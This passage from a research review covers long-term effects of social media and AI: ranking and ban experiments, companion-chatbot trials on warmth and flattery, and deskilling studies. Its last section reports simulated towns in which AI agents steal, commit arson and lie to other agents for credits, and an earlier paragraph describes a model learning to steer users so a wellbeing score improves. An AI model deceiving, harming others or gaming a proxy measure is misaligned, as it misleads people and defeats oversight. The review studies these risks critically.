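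The other objection is that removing a ranked feed may not undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or date-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from date order to ranking moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. One likely reason is that the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after switching to date order. Meta's users had used ranked feeds for years, so the 2020 experiments could have missed a lasting effect of this kind.

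Like the platforms' own long comparisons with date-ordered feeds, these experiments can't measure how ranking affects what politicians and publishers choose to post.

### The dispute over adolescents

Researchers disagree most about teenagers. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents. Analysts can choose among many reasonable measures and adjustments, so the researchers ran thousands of combinations. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Later work on social media is broadly consistent with this. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews of reviews have found only small associations between social media use and mental health.

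A figure of 0.4% could reflect substantial harm to many teenagers or no harm at all. Suppose half of teenagers are heavy users, and heavy use lowers wellbeing by 0.6 standard deviations in a fifth of them but doesn't affect the rest. Heavy users would then average 0.12 standard deviations below other teenagers, which accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, and a tenth of all teenagers would be substantially harmed. The same figure could also arise without any harm if unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

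The psychologist Candice Odgers emphasised this second possibility in her 2024 *Nature* review of Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. Haidt argues that phones and social media changed childhood even for children without accounts, because their friends stopped meeting in person. If so, comparing users with non-users in the same school would understate the harm, since both groups suffer it.

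The harm may also depend on age. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) found that, among young people in the UK, heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later mainly at certain ages, including 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. The study doesn't establish that social media caused the decline, but an average over all teenagers would understate the link at those ages.

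The evidence rules out a large average difference between individual users and non-users, but not serious harm to a minority or harm that whole peer groups share. More surveys of the same type won't settle whether either harm exists.

### What the US lawsuits have disclosed

The companies held some of the missing evidence. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes documents that US school districts obtained through their lawsuit. In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts allege that Meta then ended the work and did not publish the result.

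Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*. A staff member had privately insisted that the evidence was valid. A one-week study of people who know they have quit has real weaknesses, but a much larger experiment by Allcott and colleagues later found an improvement in the same direction. If Meta was worried about the method, it could have run a better study in 2020.

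The trials have tested little of this evidence so far. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In October Meta settled during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Snap, the only remaining defendant, then settled as well (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Thousands of cases are still pending. The first school district chosen for trial also settled, and the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, expects the next district's trial in January 2027.

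A verdict decides whether a company is liable to one person, so it can't show the average effect. A settlement leaves the evidence untested, but the largest one, which Meta agreed to in August 2026, may still produce some evidence. Meta will pay nearly every US state and territory a total of at least $12.2 billion. According to the Minnesota Attorney General (2026), the total could rise to $17.1 billion if companies such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms.

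The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the terms, which need court approval. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent could lift either. Meta would stop showing them like counts. The daily limit would drop to one hour if other platforms agreed to similar terms. Meta (2026) argues that the protections will only be truly effective if TikTok and YouTube adopt them, which fits Bursztyn and colleagues' account of why people find it hard to leave social media while others stay.

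If Meta makes all these changes for every teenager on the same day, researchers will struggle to find out which changes helped. Introducing them in a random order across states would let researchers find out, and would take little extra effort.

### First results from Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed 4,121 children and their parents just before the law took effect. The first official evaluation, the regulator's *Early days, early insights* (2026), covers 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered that survey and a follow-up about three months later.

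| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who say most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who say those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

After Australia's social media ban for under-16s, children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. This is almost no evidence about whether social media harms them, because most who had accounts kept them. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The share using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). In a smaller study by Barnes,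 Hall and colleagues (2026), *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026).

The first survey would probably have missed a modest improvement in wellbeing among children who lost their accounts. Account ownership fell by about 10 percentage points, so if losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, the average over all children would rise by only 0.02. With 803 children and a correlation of 0.5 between each child's two scores, the standard error is about 0.035, which is larger than that rise.

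The decline in the belief that everyone uses social media is more interesting because it may be a leading indicator. If the harm comes partly from fear of missing out, this belief should change before wellbeing does. The surveys planned for 6, 12 and 24 months after the start could test that. But the law began everywhere in Australia on the same day, so the evaluation has no comparison group of Australian children the same age who weren't subject to it.

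### Randomising whole communities

An evaluator who expects effects to spread between people can randomise schools or towns instead of individuals. A stronger version also varies the share of people in each community who get the product. For example, researchers could randomly decide for each school whether no pupils, a random half or all pupils get an app, and then measure wellbeing on a 100-point scale.

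| School | Pupils with the app | Pupils without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the app | – | 70 |
| Half the pupils get it | 66 | 65 |
| Everyone gets it | 64 | – |

A standard experiment inside the half-and-half schools would find that the app raises wellbeing by one point, but comparing whole schools shows that it lowers wellbeing by six. The harm to non-users is five points, which is how much worse off pupils without the app are in the half-and-half schools than in schools where nobody has it.

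Randomising whole schools loses information, as randomising whole classes does. If the outcomes of m pupils in a school have a correlation of ρ, those pupils provide as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) unconnected pupils. With a correlation of 0.02, 100 pupils in a school provide as much information as about 34 unconnected pupils, and 1,000 provide only as much as about 48. Adding schools therefore improves precision much more than adding pupils to each school. With 100 pupils per school, an effect of 0.06 standard deviations would be about 2.5 times its standard error if each group had 100 schools, but about equal to its standard error if each group had 20.

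Pupils also have friends at other schools, so a product's effects can spread between the groups being compared. Researchers can reduce this spillover by randomising whole towns, but then they have fewer units to compare. The design works best for products that people use mainly within their own community, as college students did with the early Facebook.

Companies that release a product gradually can do this cheaply by randomizing the order in which places get it. A developer introducing a companion chatbot school by school could compare early schools with those still waiting, without permanently denying anyone the chatbot. Before the first release, it would have to measure pupils' wellbeing and name the groups most likely to be harmed. Braghieri and colleagues could study Facebook only because colleges had already been surveying students' health for other reasons.

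Outside researchers also need the data before a decision is made. The election experiments ended in December 2020, but the first results appeared in July 2023 and the results on emotional state in 2025. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, described its relationship with Meta as "independence by permission". Milli and colleagues did not need Meta's permission because they collected posts through a browser extension that users chose to install.

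## Following people who use AI for weeks and months

Researchers ran most of the social media experiments years after the products had spread. They have started earlier with AI. Several groups have randomly assigned people to different models, followed them for days or weeks, and asked about their lives outside the product. Researchers can also test what people do without the AI.

### The steps of a long trial

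1. Choose the late outcomes, publish the choice, and measure those outcomes in everyone before the trial starts.
2. Randomly assign people to versions of a model that differ in one behaviour, such as how much it flatters.
3. Give a further random group no AI.
4. Repeat the same measurements on a fixed schedule.
5. At the end, take the AI away and give everyone the same tasks.
6. Test people again some weeks after they stop, to find out whether the effect fades.
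7. Analyse people in the groups they started in, and try to reach those who left.

The fourth step turns two isolated results into a trajectory, and the length of the trial matters a great deal for how accurately researchers can estimate it. Suppose they measure a person once a week for n weeks and fit a straight line. If the noise in each measurement has standard deviation σ, the standard error of that person's weekly change is

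σ × √(12/(n³ − n))

That is 0.45σ for four weeks and 0.15σ for eight. Doubling the length cuts the error to about a third, whereas averaging over twice as many people cuts it only to 71%. (People also differ in how fast they really change, and only a larger sample averages that out.)

### Warm and cold versions of one model

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone talked to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied how strongly its replies encouraged a relationship. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity towards warmth, humour and claims of personal feeling. During each conversation, they multiplied this vector by a dose λ and added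 it at one of the model's middle layers. The five doses ran from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), and a dose of zero left the model unchanged.

A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to drop it. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while the steered model hardly changed.

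The five versions scored nearly the same on measures of ability. On most of 12 standard benchmarks, they scored within 2–5% of the unmodified model, and people rated the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout the month.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the gap shrank by 0.36 points per session. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap would have closed after roughly 12 more sessions, but the trial ended too soon to test this.

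Signs of attachment showed the opposite pattern. Each Friday, people rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Their ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions and also rose faster. But sadness grew in every group, mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the AI, so part of the increase may be ordinary regret at an ending. People felt less understood as the month went on, and this feeling declined faster with the warm versions.

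People who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate study by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions roughly a month later. Warmth had no detectable effect on this inclination, so a one-session test would probably have missed the increase.

Using a warm version of the AI for four weeks, rather than a cold one, had no measurable effect on psychosocial health. The difference in emotional health between the two versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.05. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and this trial's results make even a difference of that size between the versions unlikely. For loneliness and social connection, the estimated difference was 0.04, with a plausible range from −0.02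 to 0.10.

This comparison is between warm and cold AI, because the trial had no group that went without AI. The closest substitute is the group that had a single conversation, but Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned only the topics within each study, not which study people joined. Compared with people who had one conversation, those who discussed UK politics for a month ended with slightly better emotional health, and those who discussed personal matters ended about the same. Discussing personal matters with the AI may therefore have meant missing a small benefit rather than suffering harm.

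About 23% of participants grew sadder about the conversations ending even as they came to like the AI less. The researchers estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version also discusses emotional topics. The pattern resembles early dependence, but it isn't a diagnosis and doesn't necessarily mean these people were harmed.

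Engagement and attachment both peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on that scale, and models had been getting warmer since 2023. A developer who picked a version by its first-session ratings would tend to pick a moderately warm one, the kind people also became most attached to.

Two features of the trial limit what it can establish. The trial paid participants for conversations of a set length, so people who grew attached to the AI could not respond by talking to it for much longer. The steering also made the model more sycophantic (more likely to tell users what they want to hear) as well as warmer. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used, so some of the apparent effects of warmth may be effects of sycophancy.

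### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks after randomly assigning them to a flattering AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. All three AIs were the same version of GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone. People had 12 conversations about possibly unwise things they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

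In session after session, people felt more understood by the flattering AI than by the neutral one, found it more helpful and felt better afterwards. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

Outside the conversations, the results were less favourable. People in the flattering group rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The gap is 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The flattering group spent as much time with other people as before.

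This result calls for caution, partly because the researchers classed the satisfaction measure as exploratory, though they registered it in advance. Three of their four main outcomes showed no significant difference between flattering and neutral AI: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above average. It is also unclear from the reported gap whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral advice raised it. The group without AI could help settle that, but its members answered only the first and last surveys.

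The fourth main outcome, where people would take a personal problem, did differ between the groups. People in the neutral group preferred friends and family over the AI by 0.37 points more than people in the flattering group did. This effect appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so even a short trial could have found it if the researchers had asked about friends and family as well as the AI.

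Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the flattering AI changes what people compare their friends with. Its users felt almost as understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, and this feeling statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the researchers randomised flattery but not the feeling of being understood.

About 16% of people with an AI dropped out before the last session. The analysis included every answer they gave before leaving. This works if people with the same recorded answers are equally likely to drop out, whatever happens to them next. It would fail if, for example, some left because a new friendship had made them happier.

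In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people tended to say they chose it because they felt understood, and they were no more likely than others to call its advice the most useful. Developers who train on choices made after a few minutes will therefore tend to get a flattering model, regardless of how it affects users' satisfaction with their friends three weeks later.

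### Five days with a personalised model

Developers increasingly give models memory of their users. Many researchers expected this to deepen attachment, but memory had mostly null effects in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, made personalisation its main subject. It analysed data from 992 people who talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI had memory of earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and the control group's had no information about the user.

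Closeness to the AI and its perceived competence and usefulness rose with repeated use, at about the same rate in all three groups, regardless of personalisation.

After one session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the AI's advice, but by the fifth session the gap had narrowed considerably. First-day data alone could have misled an evaluator into concluding that personalisation makes people wary in the long run. The model with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its different instructions may explain why its group was less willing at first.

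The groups also reported being equally open with the AI, yet the number of personal details in each conversation grew faster with the model that had memory. Although exploratory, this finding is a good reason to collect both self-reports and messages.

After the five days, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking humans had declined in the control and memory groups, but in the questionnaire group it held steady for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues had no group without AI, so answering questions about difficult relationships might have caused the decline by itself. They also excluded people who didn't finish the study, nearly a tenth of those who started.

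### Evidence of benefit, and of no effect

Some AI products seem to help their users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a semester-long randomised trial of the Flourish app at several institutions. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but slightly faster among people with the app. Their sense of belonging also improved more, and their resilience rose while the control group's stayed steady. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it. The social effects were tiny, at 0.03 to 0.04 on a standardised scale, and an app built for wellbeing may differ a lot from a general chatbot.

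Following ordinary users gives a less certain answer because they aren't randomly assigned to groups. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. But among those who kept using a chatbot, more intense use at the first survey did not predict lower wellbeing at the second, after adjusting for initial wellbeing (estimate −0.02, range −0.13 to 0.09). People who continue may be the ones the chatbot suits, and surveying them provides little evidence about those who stopped.

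### Learning less with an AI's help

Skill tests have an advantage over questionnaires about feelings because researchers can take the AI away and count correct answers. Liu's randomised trials found that AI help reduced later performance and persistence, but they also show how easily such a test can exaggerate the harm.

In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. Those using GPT-5 then lost access to it without warning, and everyone got three more problems. The second experiment repeated this with some changes.

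| | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, on the grounds that they couldn't do fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers. The rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak students in the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu applied the rule to a short test taken before anyone had the AI. The gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Evaluators should therefore exclude people based only on measurements made before the treatment starts.

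The harm was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't show that hints are harmless. Those who ignored the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, although both had worked without AI help. The people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the earlier test did not differ significantly.

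Software engineers showed a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for more than a year. InfoQ (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. Engineers who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This comparison is only suggestive because the groups were small and participants chose how to use the AI.

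An experiment can get around this self-selection by varying how easy it is to ask for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. They asked for help more often when asking was easier, and those who asked did worse afterwards. Suppose an evaluator makes asking easier for a randomly chosen group, so that ability doesn't affect who is in it. Suppose also that 70% of that group ask for help, compared with 30% of the others, and that the group's average later score is 2 points lower. If easier access affects scores only by leading more people to ask, the help lowered the scores of the extra 40% by 2/0.4 = 5 points on average.

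All these experiments lasted hours at most. They show that people learn less during a session in which an AI does the work, but not whether the loss accumulates over a year or disappears once people start practising again. Usage records cover years, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that they show people using skills they already have and give little evidence of whether anyone is acquiring new ones.

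*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, looking for a style of practice associated with AI. It combined their records with results from contests that forbid AI. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of this style tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the teams of two elite competitions. Among newer competitors who reached one of these contests, those who shifted further towards the style tended to perform better without AI. One possible explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it to practise more rather than to avoid practising. The study can't prove this, because talented programmers may improve whatever tools they use.

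### Whether experts lose a skill they already have

Failing to learn something new is different from losing an established skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss among clinicians, the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues mentioned earlier. At four Polish centres, it compared 795 procedures from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

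Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
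|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after the AI was taken away differed significantly from its rate before, so the researchers found no loss of skill and no lasting gain.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the same centres were using AI for other procedures, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI had been removed. Doctors might get used to the AI pointing out polyps, then recover their old habits when they work without it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

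The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a substantial loss either. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors' procedures after the AI took place an average of 17 months later than those before it. Doctors early in their careers usually improve over such a period, which could have hidden a loss. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after hospitals introduced AI. The study can't show how much the doctors would have improved without the AI, although a commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it reassuring.

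A better trial would randomly assign some doctors to start using AI a year later than others and have both groups do a fixed share of procedures without it. Comparing the groups in the same month would remove the effects of season and ordinary learning. Testing everyone again three months after removing the AI would show whether any loss is temporary.

### Training models on later outcomes

Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's judgements of single replies. Denton and colleagues call the resulting neglect of later consequences "alignment myopia". They also warn against fixing this as many recommendation systems did, by optimising for users who keep coming back, possibly out of dependence.

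Denton and colleagues want developers to train AI systems for several goals at different times. Sometimes the goals agree, as when a clear explanation both pleases a student and teaches something. Where they conflict, the developer would have to choose a balance openly. The main practical obstacle is that user studies usually produce results after a model is finished, and those results rarely reach the people who design its training.

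*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of how users change, collections of conversations that span months, and training methods that use both. Trials would establish causes, and field studies would show how people normally use AI. Researchers could use simulated users to explore conversations too dangerous to try on people.

A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious about the subject, but ten mentions spread over ten weeks may indicate a serious problem. The amount of text could be identical in both cases, so an evaluation needs dates to tell them apart.

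Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to use such measurements. Developers could collect preferences over longer periods, or convert a user's messages into a series of scores and look for sudden acceleration towards a harmful state. They could also reward a model for predicted improvements in the user, or have it change its behaviour when a score crosses a threshold.

Rewarding predicted improvements is the riskiest of these ideas. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a loneliness score computed from text is a weak approximation, and that users may have symptoms they never mention. If a developer rewards the model when the score falls, the model may learn to steer people away from talking about loneliness. The score would then improve while users stayed as lonely as before, a failure possible with any surrogate measure that developers optimise.

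A single wellbeing score at the end of a study also can't show which replies helped. Someone who has five conversations a week, with ten replies in each, receives 650 replies in 13 weeks. Randomised trials can avoid this problem by comparing whole patterns of AI behaviour. If a trial found that heavy flattery makes people less satisfied with their friends, developers could penalise flattery in ordinary training without tracing its effect on any one user.

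Most of this data belongs to AI companies. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting users donate anonymised conversations and change their consent during a study. They also note that existing psychological scales have a Western bias, so a model trained on them might promote one culture's idea of a good life.

### Who decides what is good for users

That bias is part of a wider objection that long-horizon training lets developers decide what is good for people. Most participants in the choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the flattering AI. A company that withholds it overrules them for an outcome they may not care about. A person with a deadline may want an answer without wanting to get better at finding it. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, acknowledge the problem of paternalism and say that no single fixed idea of welfare should replace what users want now.

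Training on immediate ratings isn't neutral either, since the developer has chosen to count the first few minutes and ignore the following months. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that the priorities of designers and investors already shape chatbots in ways that don't match what users need. But this supports giving users more say over the goals, and a company that trains for "wellbeing" could define the word to suit its business.

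One answer is to rely on users' later judgement. People in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to like the cold versions more over the month, so a developer who used their week-four ratings would put less weight on warmth without imposing an outside standard. But a month of use also changes the people doing the judging. The warm versions made people more interested in AI companionship and somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. If someone approves of an AI after a year of talking to it, those conversations may be part of the reason.

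Another answer is to ask people which style of AI they want before they start using it. A student could choose hints over answers at the beginning of term, when no homework is due the next morning. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles is enough, because most people in their study picked the flattering style even after trying the alternatives. But those people used each AI for only a few minutes and weren't told what happens after three weeks. A trial could give that information to some users, selected at random, before they choose, and ask months later whether users are glad of their choice.

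The objection is strongest when only the user bears the consequences and the evidence of harm is weak. A difference of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, from an exploratory measure, is a poor reason to refuse adults the style of conversation they prefer. The objection is much weaker when a doctor's unaided detection rate falls, because the consequences fall on patients, who had no part in choosing the software.

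## Running AI agents for days or weeks in simulated worlds

Researchers can put AI agents (models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps) in a simulated town or business, let them run for days or weeks, and then restart the same world with a different model. In a trial with real users, the same people can't live through the same year with each assistant, and any harm an assistant does is real. Simulations avoid both problems for outcomes that depend on how agents behave.

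### How to build the test

1. Fix the starting conditions. Every model gets the same world, instructions, tools and money.
2. Give the agents a lasting memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for weeks needs files in which it records what happened.
3. Make something scarce. An agent that can't run out of money or energy never has to choose between keeping a rule and staying in business.
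4. Run each model several times, because a small early accident can change everything that follows.
5. Log every action and message, so that researchers can later check what the agents claimed against what they did.
6. Choose several outcome measures in advance, including measures of harm that a good main score could hide.

The fourth step is expensive and easy to skimp on. Agents in the same world affect one another, so a town of ten agents counts as one observation. If a town dies out in all n runs, the true chance of survival could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the 95% confidence level. That is 63% after three runs, 26% after ten and about 10% after thirty.

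### Five towns of ten agents

The simulated towns of Akkil and colleagues follow most of this method. Each town had more than 40 places to visit, over 120 tools, and real weather and news from New York. Four of the five towns used a single model for all ten agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

Every agent had a role, such as explorer or resource strategist, and started with three credits. Its energy fell constantly, and it died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. To earn credits, agents presented their achievements to each other and voted on who deserved the money. They could also give credits away or steal them. Any agent could propose a law at the town hall, and the law passed if 70% of the agents supported it. The instructions described violence and theft as crimes, but the software let agents punch each other, steal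 credits and set fire to buildings.

The table gives results from one run of each town. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and arsons.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Verified deceptions | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 | 15 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

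All the agents in the GPT-5-mini town were dead within seven days. They had neglected the actions they needed to survive and cast no votes, yet the town would rank second if an evaluator counted only crimes.

Totals are also misleading when towns last for different lengths of time. The Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in fifteen days and the Grok agents committed 183 in about four days. Gemini's total is nearly four times Grok's, but both towns had about 46 crimes a day. In the mixed town, the total rose steeply and then levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, according to the web account by Akkil and colleagues. The deaths are a simpler explanation for the levelling off than the agents having learned restraint.

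The Claude town looks best on crime and survival and worst on deception. In a typical case, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, but the town's records showed that it still had credits. Crime counts don't include such lies, because lying requires only ordinary speech. Akkil and colleagues had another language model read all 70,489 logged actions for signs of deception, then compared its flags with the records. Only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town held up, partly because the model had flagged truthful reports of theft and arson as fabrications.

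Even so, the figure of 18 doesn't show that Claude agents were the least honest. It leaves out 11 flags for declared experiments, in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react. All 29 flags come from about six episodes, because a lie told to five agents counts five times. The Claude town also lasted much longer than the Grok town, and both had roughly one verified deception a day. In the Gemini town, half of the 16 flags concerned claims that no record could confirm or refute.

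The voting figures are just as hard to interpret. Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as rubber-stamping and 55–85% as healthy, but they chose these bands themselves. The rules may have produced some of the agreement. A proposal counted its author as a supporter, so it passed automatically after six more votes in favour. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that voting often stopped before the remaining three agents could register any disagreement.

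### How the same models behaved in mixed company

Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived among copies of themselves, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. Gemini's rate was also lower in the mixed town, at 4.2% compared with 5.3% among copies of itself. Two models had slightly higher rates in the mixed town: GPT-5-mini went from 0.4% to 0.5%, and Claude from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues conclude that agents partly adopt the norms of the population around them.

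The change in Grok's behaviour is large, but other things may explain part of it. In the Grok town, the first punch drew an immediate punch in return, and such exchanges continued until the town died out. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, so a punch was less likely to hit another agent that would punch back. The towns also had different models in the role of "conflict mediator", whose instructions begin "You manufacture productive conflict" and recommend physical confrontations. In the Grok town, the mediator was a Grok agent and took part in that first fight. In the mixed town, it was a Gemini agent that broke rules in only 0.6% of its actions, so the role doesn't always lead to violence.

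Claude's increase consists of a single episode. A Gemini agent had twice burned down the home of a Claude agent called Kade. On the tenth day, Kade threatened the Gemini agent once and stole from it twice. This justifies testing how models respond to provocation, but it's too little evidence that their general behaviour changed. Gemini's average in the mixed town also depends on very few agents, since two Gemini agents were responsible for 216 of the 237 violations that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents there. A better experiment would run many mixed towns and randomly reassign the models to roles in each.

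A group of agents can also do harm when each one serves its own user well. Suppose ten users share a pool, and taking one more unit from it gives one user 1 point but removes 3 points from the group, split equally among all ten. An agent that works for that user alone would take the unit because its user gains 0.7 points overall, while an agent that works for all ten would leave it because taking it loses them 2 points in total.

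A group's behavior may depend both on which models are in it and on whose interests each agent serves. A developer who plans to sell one agent to every employee in a company should therefore test several copies together, with different users and a shared budget.

### How much weight the town results can bear

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall pattern stayed the same, but their figures come from one representative run per town. As the earlier calculation shows, exceptions could still be common even when a handful of runs match. Even the counts for that run are uncertain, since the 352 crimes in the web account don't match the paper's 237 violations by individual agents.

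The researchers used cheaper versions of the models to save money, and the developers have since released much stronger ones. Akkil and colleagues decline to rank the models. Angelo (2026) ranked them by crime and stability in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, but the deception results show that this ranking was premature.

A more basic problem is that the instructions contradict each other. They list punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, which every agent needs, but also state that physical violence is criminal. The intelligence specialist's instructions include "Take what you can". The crime rate therefore partly measures how a model handles contradictory instructions in something that resembles a role-playing game. That is useful to know, but an agent that burns down a library in the simulation may still behave well when doing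 accounting work.

Emergence AI, the start-up behind the study, is also promoting its platform. In its online account of the study, the company uses the results to argue that AI systems need formally verified safety controls, which are mathematically proven to block certain actions. The study didn't test such controls in any town, so it can't show that they would have helped. But the company has released the prompts and logs, so outsiders can check its counts.

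### Agents that run a business

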